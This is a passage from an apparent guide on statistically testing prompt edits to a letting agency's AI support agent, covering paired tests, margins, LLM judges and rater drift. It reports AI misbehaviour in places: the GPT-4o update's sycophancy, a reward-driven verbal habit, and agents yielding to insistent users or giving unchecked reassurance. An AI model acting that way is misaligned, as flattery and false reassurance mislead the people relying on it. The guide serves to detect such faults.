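Before testing the candidate, the agency runs the baseline twice on all 300 cases and compares the runs as if one used a new prompt. Suppose 11 cases pass only in the first run and 9 only in the second. The prompt did not change, so all 20 differences are due to chance. With that many differences, the pass rates of two runs of the same prompt would be within about 2.9 percentage points of each other 95% of the time (1.96 × √20 / 300). A fall of one or two points under a new prompt could therefore easily be chance,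 but a fall of 4.7 points would be unusual by chance alone.

Both runs use the same 300 messages, so this check measures only how much the answers vary between runs. It doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different 300 messages. Wang also warns against estimating chance variation from the overall scores of a few runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one that used the result of every question.

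The agency therefore saves each result with its case number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for individual problems but did not link them between the conditions it compared, so it could not run a paired test.

A release threshold may be too sensitive if it was set without comparing the baseline with itself. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested an automatic release gate by planting faults in prompts for handling support tickets. Removing key safety rules lowered the share of answers that followed policy by more than 90 points, too large a drop to mistake for chance. On one of the two datasets, a subtler fault also failed the gate, although it lowered two quality scores by only one and two points. Each dataset contributed 60 cases, so a single changed result moves the score by 1.7 points. The gate was right to reject the prompt because the fault was real, but a gate that sensitive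 might well reject a baseline compared with itself.

### Counting the cases that change

The agency sorts its 300 guarded cases by their results under the two prompts.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 240 | 24 |
| Baseline fails | 10 | 26 |

The edit broke 24 cases and mended 10. The other 266 had the same result under both prompts, so they give no evidence about which prompt is better. If the edit had no real effect, a changed case would be as likely to break as to mend, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b broken cases and c mended ones, it is

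χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 10)² / 34 = 5.76.

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the edit had no effect. Here it is about 0.016, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used the same test to compare prompts that varied in persona, format and urgency.

The agency also needs to know how large the fall might be. The standard error of the difference is

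√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or about 1.9 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 8.4 points, the range of true falls that fit the data reasonably well. If the agency had treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the interval would have run from a gain of 0.9 points to a fall of 10.3, and it could not have ruled out chance. Both calculations take the judge's grades as correct.

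The overall average hides that most of the fall came from the deadline slice. In that slice of 50 cases, 11 broke and one mended, a fall of 20 points. In the other 250 cases, 13 broke and 9 mended, a fall of 1.6 points that chance could easily produce. The formula for χ² is only approximate when few cases change, so *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to an exact version of the test below 25 changed cases. The exact version treats each changed case as a fair coin toss. For the 12 changed cases in the deadline slice, the probability that at least 11 go the same way by chance is 2 × 13/4096, or about 0.006.

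*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses, and a way to pool the changed cases from several tasks before testing. Pooling helps to detect a small loss spread over many slices, but it would have made the agency's loss on deadlines harder to detect.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the edit had broken five deadline cases and fixed none. The score would have fallen by ten points, but the p-value would be 0.0625, above the cutoff. The agency could truthfully report "no significant difference", but only because 50 cases were too few to rule out chance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that such a result is equally consistent with the two versions being equivalent and with the test being too small. If a team accepted "no significant difference" as proof that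 an edit was safe, it could get almost any edit through by testing fewer cases.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least the margin. The candidate passes only if the data rule that out. The team calculates the interval for the fall and checks that its upper end is below the margin. Suppose the agency has set a margin of three points for the guarded cases as a whole, in addition to the margin for each behaviour. The upper end of the interval for those cases is 8.4 points, so the candidate fails.

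The two kinds of test can give any combination of answers. The last three rows of this table are invented.

| 95% interval for the fall, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to be within a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 8.4 (the agency's candidate) | Yes | No |
| −2 to 6 | No | No |
| −1 to 2 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes a real difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which compared models on English and Korean puzzles, found statistically significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within its ten-point margin.

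The second row is inconclusive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a three-point margin to test whether compressed coding models did about as well as less compressed ones. Models of one size passed clearly. Those of two other sizes narrowly missed, with p-values of 0.051, which does not show that compression harmed them. The paper used a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk at the harmful end. The agency's 90% interval would end at 7.8 points instead of 8.4, and the candidate would still fail.

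*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a margin of two points, about the smallest that its paired comparisons could test, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes are serious. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data would support. For the agency's candidate, that is about eight points. This figure is a useful summary of the risk, but it cannot replace a margin set in advance, because a team could decide after seeing it that eight points was acceptable.

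### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real fall of a given size. To detect a fall of size δ with 80% power at the 5% level, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S / δ²

cases, where S is the variance of the difference for one case.

If the baseline and candidate are run on different cases, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, S is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337, and each prompt needs about 2,900 cases. If they are run on the same cases and 9% change result, with 6% going from pass to fail and 3% from fail to pass, S is 0.09 − 0.03², or about 0.089, and about 780 cases are enough. In Miller's illustration of a paired test, which uses somewhat different assumptions, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. Halving the fall that a team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

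With 300 cases, of which about 11% change result, the agency has 80% power to detect only falls of about 5.4 points or more, so its three-point margin is ambitious. Even an edit with no effect would pass little more than half the time, because random variation alone gives an interval of about 2.9 points either side of the observed difference. Using about 580 cases would raise the pass rate for such an edit to 80%. Collecting two answers per case would help about as much, since the only variation when an edit changes nothing is between answers to the same case.

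### Running many tests at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless edits. If 40 independent guards each run such a test, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless edit is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. With the agency's six guards, it is 26%.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The team lists its m p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The p-value for deadlines, 0.006, is below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the agency can still report a regression. With 40 guards, the limit would be 0.00125, and the agency would miss a 20-point fall.

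False-discovery control is less strict. It is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the alarms raised, rather than to prevent them all. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team orders the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × j/m, where j is its position, and flags everything up to that point. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.0045 and 0.006, and the rest are large. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five, but Holm–Bonferroni flags only the first. False-discovery control suits a broad search in which staff will read the flagged slices anyway.

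If a candidate must pass every non-inferiority guard, adding guards does not make a harmful edit more likely to be released, because the edit must still pass the guard for the behaviour it damages. The team therefore needs no correction for that risk. But each extra guard is another chance to block a harmless edit. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent guards, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. The agency should therefore set margins for a few behaviours that matter, with enough cases for each, and use false-discovery control to search the rest.

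### Rare failures

Some failures are serious even if they are rare. If the agent mishandles a share r of emergency messages, it has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of handling n independent cases without a failure. When r is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is still about 5%, so a clean run of 300 cannot rule out a failure rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

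The agency has only 50 emergency cases. If the candidate passes all of them, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, or about one tenant in 17. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running the same 50 messages 20 times each would show whether the agent handles those messages reliably, but not whether it recognises a gas leak described in other words.

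### AgentAssay: stopping a test early

Repeated runs cost money, so a team may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking an ordinary p-value after every run raises the risk of a false alarm. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a sequential test that accounts for the repeated checks. The test keeps a running tally of the evidence for two possibilities, for example that an agent still passes 90% of the time or that it has dropped to 80%. In this example, each passed run lowers the tally by 0.12 and each failed run raises it by 0.69. With Bhardwaj's error limits, testing stops when the tally falls to −2.25, which counts as an overall pass, or rises to 2.89, which counts as a fail.

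Besides pass and fail, AgentAssay has a third verdict, "inconclusive". If the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, a pass verdict takes about 200 runs. When AgentAssay compares two versions, a result that is not significant counts as a pass only if the test had enough power. This prevents a team from passing an edit by running too few tests.

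Across four models and three kinds of task, sequential testing used 22 runs per check instead of a fixed 100, a 78% saving that cut the average cost from $0.287 to $0.064. But the agents passed every run, which is the easiest case for a sequential test. In the example with 90% and 80%, an agent that never fails reaches the stopping point after 20 runs, and each failure delays it. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhardwaj puts the usual saving at about 50%.

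AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as tool use, length and cost, and test whether the fingerprints have shifted. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of 86% for this method and zero for pass/fail testing. However, no pass rate fell in the experiment, and Bhardwaj had not planted any regressions. The 86% is therefore how often the method flagged a change in behaviour, whether or not the change was harmful. The agency's edit is meant to shorten replies, so the fingerprints should shift even if the edit works perfectly.

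The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored runs, which a new prompt doesn't have. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a team can reuse old results for the baseline but has to run the new prompt.

### AgentEval: regression alerts in use

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested regression alerts on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. A judge grades each step of an agent's work. AgentEval compares versions with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing cases and recalculates the difference each time. It combines this with a threshold of two standard deviations from past scores.

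The researchers simulated six kinds of update on the three agents. Of the regressions AgentEval reported, 88% were real, and it found 94% of all the real ones. It correctly reported no regression after a harmless rewording of a prompt. There were only 18 combinations of update and agent, so one more error would move either figure by several points. Grading only the final answer required four times as many cases for the same statistical power.

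Results were less clear in a four-month pilot with 18 engineers. AgentEval raised 23 alerts, which the paper counts as detected regressions. The teams judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. In one case, a prompt edit replaced a structured instruction with a free-form one, and the customer service agent got worse at filling in the details for an account lookup. The team reversed the edit within hours. In another, a data format change raised the document agent's average score by 2 points but lowered its score on long documents by 11, which only a separate set of unusual cases revealed.

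## Testing tone and judgement

The statistics for comparing two prompts start from a list of passes and failures. The letting agency can draw up this list for legal deadlines, because the tenancy record gives one right date. The list is harder to draw up for tone, or for judgement, which here means knowing when to make an exception to a rule.

The right tone depends on the tenant and the occasion. A breezy reply suits someone asking where to keep a bicycle, but it would hurt someone who is ending a lease because a partner has died. Judgement depends on context too. The new persona line caps replies at 80 words, but a sensible agent would exceed that limit for a tenant who asks for every step in contesting a deduction.

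Some replies are fine occasionally but become a problem when repeated too often. "Oh no, that sounds miserable!" is a good opening for a tenant without hot water. If a hundred replies open this way, including those about parking permits, tenants will see it as a formula, even though no single reply deserves to fail. The agency can limit how often a known phrase appears, but it needs other methods to find habits it didn't anticipate.

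Competent raters also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and trained together for 90 minutes, but the reliability of a single rating was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight qualities they rated, and 0.20 for empathy. A reliability of 1 would mean that ratings differed only because the replies did.

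Much of the disagreement was about standards. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for clarity about the limits of an AI, reserving high grades for replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues point out that the average of two such ratings reflects neither expert's view. Adding raters would not settle this kind of dispute, so the agency has to decide which standard it wants before anyone grades.

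### What judges can measure

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how well judges rate manner. Contreras collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to everyday requests. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the replies on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own company. People recruited online also rated 300 of the replies, with about three ratings for each.

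On single replies, the correlation between people's ratings and the judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Deference means accepting the user's framing and withholding judgement, and guardedness means caution or refusal. The table shows all five traits. The first two columns of figures use the intraclass correlation, a stricter measure that is also lowered when one side scores consistently higher than the other.

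| Trait | People with each other, single replies | People and judges, single replies | People and judges, averages for 25 models (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The human ratings were noisy, which limits how well any judge can match them. Even a judge that scored every reply perfectly would be expected to correlate with the human average at only about √R, where R is the reliability of that average. For guardedness, the limit is √0.43, or about 0.66, so the judges' correlation of 0.60 is close to the maximum. For deference, the limit is √0.20, or about 0.45, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain why the judges' correlation was as low as 0.14.

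These correlations are too low for such a judge to pass or fail individual replies on tone. If scores follow a bell curve, and staff and the judge each fail the half of the replies they score lowest, they would agree on about 70% of replies with a correlation of 0.60. With a correlation of 0.14, they would agree on about 54%, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The agency's own correlations might be lower, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high judge scores, which tends to raise correlations, and replies from one support agent probably vary less.

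Averages are more dependable because errors on single replies partly cancel out. When ratings were averaged for each model, with a median of 37 human ratings per model, the correlations between people and judges rose to between 0.38 and 0.78. The agency can therefore use a judge to compare average tone over several hundred replies to the same messages. But ranking 25 different models is probably easier than comparing two prompts on one model. For deference, even the correlation between averages was not clearly distinguishable from chance, which matters to an agency that wants its agent to correct tenants who have misread the lease.

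Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that affects every reply. The judges' average verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge would probably rate the agency's shorter replies as much less long-winded, even if tenants still found them padded. Code can measure the length, but staff should decide whether the replies are still padded.

Asking the model how warm or cautious it is would probably not tell the agency how people will see it. In a study that Contreras designed to test such self-descriptions, their average correlation with human ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded than average.

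### Whether judges have reached human level

Huang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that judges with good instructions agree at least as well as people do. They put agreement between people rating emotional-support conversations at about 0.45. Their five judges reached 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a panel.

Those figures describe how well the judges agreed with one another. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with people's, using 64 real support conversations that the participants had rated themselves. The correlation was about 0.40, and a stricter measure that allows for tied scores gave only 0.15. They acknowledge that agreement among judges does not show agreement with people.

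In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLM judges agreed with one another and, separately, how well they agreed with people. Three people and five judges rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The judges agreed with one another about as well as the people did on whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained invented content, which the researchers class as subjective questions. But the judges' agreement with people was only 58% of the level between people for acceptable language and 66% for invented content. It was 88% for whether the answer met the requirements of the task, which a rater can check.

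Some claims that model judges match humans come from comparing the judges with the average of several raters but comparing people with one another. This favors the judges, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. On the checkable question, judges had a correlation of 0.42 with individual raters, below the 0.47 between two people. Their correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.52, which would have made them look better than people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by comparing each human rater with the other raters' combined score. The best judges from three earlier studies of software texts then fell below the human level overall, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

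On narrower questions, judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether replies broke specific rules. The kappa between judge and annotator was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between two annotators. The parity claim therefore holds for some well-defined questions, but not for overall impressions of quality. Where people agree with each other at only 0.45, a judge that matched them would still be too unreliable to decide whether a single reply passes.

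### Splitting warmth into visible acts

The agency can get more agreement between raters by asking about things they can see in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 aspects of empathy. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter explored the other person's situation (a kappa of 0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77), but much less on whether a response communicated understanding (0.29). The judge showed a similar pattern and did well on all the aspects where experts agreed closely. Its median agreement with experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' own 0.58, but the comparison favoured the judge by using the median of the three experts' ratings.

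For the agency, "warm" could become four questions:

1. Does the reply mention the tenant's particular problem?
2. If the tenant described distress or inconvenience, does the reply acknowledge it?
3. Does the reply explain what will happen next?
4. Is the reply free of blame and impatience, such as "as I already explained"?

The acts that a tone test scores have to be different from one another. Kumar and colleagues tested one set of questions that asked separately whether a person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Experts' answers overlapped so much that asking all six questions added little.

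A reply can also perform all four acts and still sound insincere, so the agency still asks which of two side-by-side replies is warmer and uses the four acts to explain the result. If the candidate is rated warmer but mentions the tenant's problem less often, its warmth may have become generic.

### Cases where the right behaviour flips

To test judgement, the agency writes pairs of messages that differ in only one detail, which should change the response. These pairs extend CheckList's directional test, because the right decision reverses from one message to the other.

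| First tenant | Second tenant | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Is upset about a deduction for a stain that was there at move-in | Is just as upset, but the move-in photos show a clean carpet | Whether the agent agrees |
| Asks which day the bins go out | Asks for every step in contesting a deduction | Whether the 80-word limit applies |
| Reports a noisy boiler and wants it repaired | Has a repair booked and only wants to say how tiring the noise is | Whether the agent offers a solution |
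| Gives notice because of a new job | Gives notice because a partner has died | The tone, but not the notice period |

Both tenants in the first pair should get sympathy, but only the first tenant is right. A pair passes only if both replies pass. An agent that always agrees would pass half the individual cases in that row but none of the pairs.

The agency can also measure how well the agent tells the two situations apart:

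D = P(agrees | tenant is right) − P(agrees | tenant is wrong).

Suppose the baseline agrees with 94% of upset tenants who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, so D is 84 points. The candidate agrees with 98% and 30%, so D falls to 68. A suite with only tenants who were right would have shown a four-point improvement.

The second half of each pair also helps catch over-application, where the model follows a new instruction in situations it was not meant for. The agency adds messages that call for little or no sympathy, such as a report of a gas leak or a request for just a phone number, and counts how often the agent offers sympathy anyway.

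Huang and colleagues give an example of how much one instruction can change a model's judgement. They measured "advice restraint", which means recognising when someone wants to be heard and does not want advice. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, while the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. They then kept the model the same, GPT-5, and added an instruction to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice. Its restraint score rose by 3.46 points according to the main judge, and by 1.67 and 1.50 according to two others. In the agency's prompt, the same instruction could stop the agent from mentioning a deadline that a tenant did not know to ask about.

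### Reading whole conversations

Some faults appear only over several turns. Repeated apologies become grating, and an agent may correct a tenant's mistake once but give in when the tenant insists. The agency scripts conversations in which a tenant repeats a wrong claim three times, with growing annoyance, and records the turn, if any, at which the agent gives in. The agent should change its answer only if the tenant provides new evidence.

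Experienced staff should read some of these conversations in full. They could follow the procedure in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations about mental health. Six clinicians each rated five practice transcripts independently, and a panel discussed what remained unclear. The clinicians then answered specific questions about each transcript with "yes", "partly" or "no". The rating software required an answer to every question, locked submitted ratings, and kept individual answers as well as the consensus.

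The agency could have two letting managers read 40 conversations each, 20 from each prompt, mixed and without labels. After answering the specific questions, each manager writes down anything else that seemed wrong. They do this before talking to each other, because discussion could hide a disagreement about standards like the one among the psychiatrists. If one manager objects to the candidate prompt's familiar tone and the other likes it, the agency should report both views and decide which it wants.

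### Raters who change their criteria

A written rubric does not guarantee a fixed standard. Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers grade the output of a model that extracted named entities, such as brands, from tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of these five first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most items.

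Seeing more output can improve a rubric, but the developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule had moved their standard towards what the model already did. Another risk is that developers grade to stay consistent with their earlier decisions, which led one to twice fail outputs that seemed acceptable. Shankar and colleagues doubted that developers would have reached final criteria with more time, and warned that any change to a prompt can shift the criteria again.

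Later researchers found similar behaviour and questioned whether it is always progress. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from a better understanding of quality and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through two rounds of grading chatbots. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that builds drift into the method. It derives criteria from the outputs by identifying what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

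A regression test can mislead if staff grade the baseline and the candidate by different standards. If they grade all the old replies on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, stricter grading on Tuesday looks like a regression. A rubric written only from old replies may also leave out faults that only the new persona causes, such as false cheerfulness.

The agency's staff therefore read a mixed, unlabelled sample from both prompts before they settle the rubric, and then grade a fresh set in random order. Near the end, they grade 20 of the early replies again without being told that they are repeats. If many verdicts have changed, the standard has drifted, so the staff agree on a final rubric and grade both sets again, as they would after any change to a judge's rubric.

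### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure to catch a change in tone occurred with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update involved retraining rather than a prompt edit, but it shows how a release can pass good tests of tone and still fail.

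OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on stored test cases, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Internal experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

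OpenAI weighed the good results against the experts' unease and decided to launch. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI mainly blamed the training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys one flattering reply may give it a thumbs-up without seeing how months of flattery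 would affect them.

The system prompt's part in the failure is less clear. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the launch had used "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The old prompt, which a user had extracted, asked the model to match the user's "vibe". The replacement asked for warmth with honesty and warned against flattery. OpenAI later said that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. It also reported that the prompt change reduced much of the harm, so wording could at least reduce sycophancy, whatever had caused it.

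A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes stronger internal objections. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

### Whether an expert's impression should block a release

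After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over poor qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, agreed that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

The argument for this policy is that a test suite covers only the behaviours someone chose to test. An experienced reader can notice a fault that has no test yet, and in OpenAI's case the experts were the only part of the process that did. More A/B data would not necessarily have helped, because users liked what was wrong with the model. Delaying a prompt edit also does little harm. If the agency holds back its new sentence for a week, tenants get another week of replies that are colder and longer than they would like.

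But the GPT-4o case became famous because the experts turned out to be right. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases a veto would stop. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest it could be many, since one strict reader might object to nearly everything. Each extra reader with a veto would also block more harmless edits, just as each extra guard does. A vague impression also gives the team little to fix, and staff who are used to the old persona may dislike the new one just because it is new.

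On balance, an expert's impression should be enough to pause a release, but not to reject it permanently. At the agency, a manager who objects has to point to the replies that caused the unease, and a second manager reads them without knowing which prompt produced them. The team then tries to name the fault and writes paired cases for it. For example, if the manager says that the agent "gives in too easily", the team can measure how often the agent agrees with tenants who are wrong. If the new cases confirm the fault, the edit fails and the team adds the cases to the suite. If they do not, a named person decides whether to release the edit and records the reasons. After a year of these records, the agency will know how often its managers' objections led the team to a real fault.

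## Finding changes that no test was written for

A letting manager who reads 40 conversations may notice a fault that no test case covers, but some changes are too rare or too slight for one reader to see. The agency can search for these by starting from the replies instead of from a list of behaviours. It runs both prompts on a wide range of messages, looks for any differences between the two sets of replies, and then checks each apparent difference on replies not used in the search.

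Suppose the agency runs 1,500 ordinary messages through the baseline and the candidate. It searches the replies to 1,000 of them and keeps the other 500 for checking.

### Counting words and formatting

The cheapest search needs no language model. For every word and short phrase, a program counts how many replies contain it under each prompt, then sorts the list by the size of the difference. It also counts features such as length, bulleted lists, exclamation marks and emoji. The agency's invented results might include these:

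| Feature | Baseline, replies out of 1,000 | Candidate, replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 90 | 410 |
| A bulleted list | 220 | 30 |
| A question mark | 310 | 190 |
| "should be fine" | 4 | 31 |

Nobody at the agency would have thought to test for the phrase "should be fine". When staff read the 31 replies, they find that the agent has started reassuring tenants about things it has not checked, including deposit claims close to the deadline.

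A list of thousands of words will contain many differences due to chance, so the agency needs the false-discovery control it uses for other broad searches. Reply length also distorts the counts, because if replies shrink from 150 words to 70, most words will appear in fewer of them. Measuring how often each word occurs per 1,000 words corrects for this, but the agency should also keep the plain count of replies containing the word, because a tenant who is no longer told about a deadline is worse off whatever the reason.

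### A habit that spread through training

Word counts helped OpenAI trace its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time.

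The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared groups of users and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In the published part of the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI asked for "playful use of language" and did not mention creatures.

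The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the Nerdy personality with a reward score, which made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit.

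OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

Comparing prompts alone could not have found the whole cause. Running one model with and without the Nerdy prompt would have shown that the prompt increased mentions of goblins. It would not have revealed the reward, and mentions that were equally common under both prompts would not have shown up as a difference. The agency's comparison has the same limitation, so the agency should save its word counts and compare them again whenever it changes the model.

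The case also shows the value of counting every word, because OpenAI checked for goblins only after someone had noticed them. But word counts would not expose an agent that agrees too readily with tenants who have misread the lease, since its vocabulary could stay the same. A person or a model has to read the replies to find that kind of change.

### Having a model propose the differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of current methods, compares two models. A language model reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two judges then compare the answers in each pair on every scale, in both orders. VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges barely agree or if it hardly separates the models, then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers the existing scales fail to tell apart.

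Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had studied how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's greater formality and length, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. A current model might do better than GPT-4o, which proposed the differences, but an invented fact looks much like a real one to a reader who does not check it.

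Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added stricter statistical checks. Their method compares an original version of a model with a changed one, and the change can be just a prompt. It works as follows:

1. Sort the test messages into groups of related messages, called contexts. The agency might use deposits, repairs and parking.
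2. Collect answers to every message from both versions, with the same settings.
3. Divide the messages in each context into a set for proposing differences and a set for testing them.
4. Show a strong model about 20 pairs of answers from one context and ask for a short description of how the two versions differ.
5. Give a second, cheaper model that description and one unseen answer, hiding which version wrote it. The model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original version.
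6. Repeat the scoring on many unseen answers and test whether the scores separate the two versions, with false-discovery control across all the descriptions.
7. Have the strong model summarise the themes that recur in the descriptions that passed.

The measure of separation is called AUC, for "area under the curve":

AUC = P(score of an original answer > score of a changed answer) + ½ × P(equal scores),

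where each answer is a random draw from its version. An AUC of 0.5 means that the description is no better than guessing, and 1 means that it separates the versions perfectly. The within-context AUC uses unseen answers from the context where the model found the difference. The cross-context AUC uses answers from the other contexts. If a difference has a high within-context AUC on deposits but a low cross-context AUC, the edit may have changed how the agent handles deposits and little else. That would still matter to a tenant with a deposit claim.

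### How well the method finds a planted persona

Pope and colleagues tested the method by planting differences and checking whether it found them. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring wealth. They tried 36 of these personas, four times each. The test messages asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the statements came from 36 contexts, one for each persona. They left out the context that matched the planted persona, so the method had to detect the persona from the other 35.

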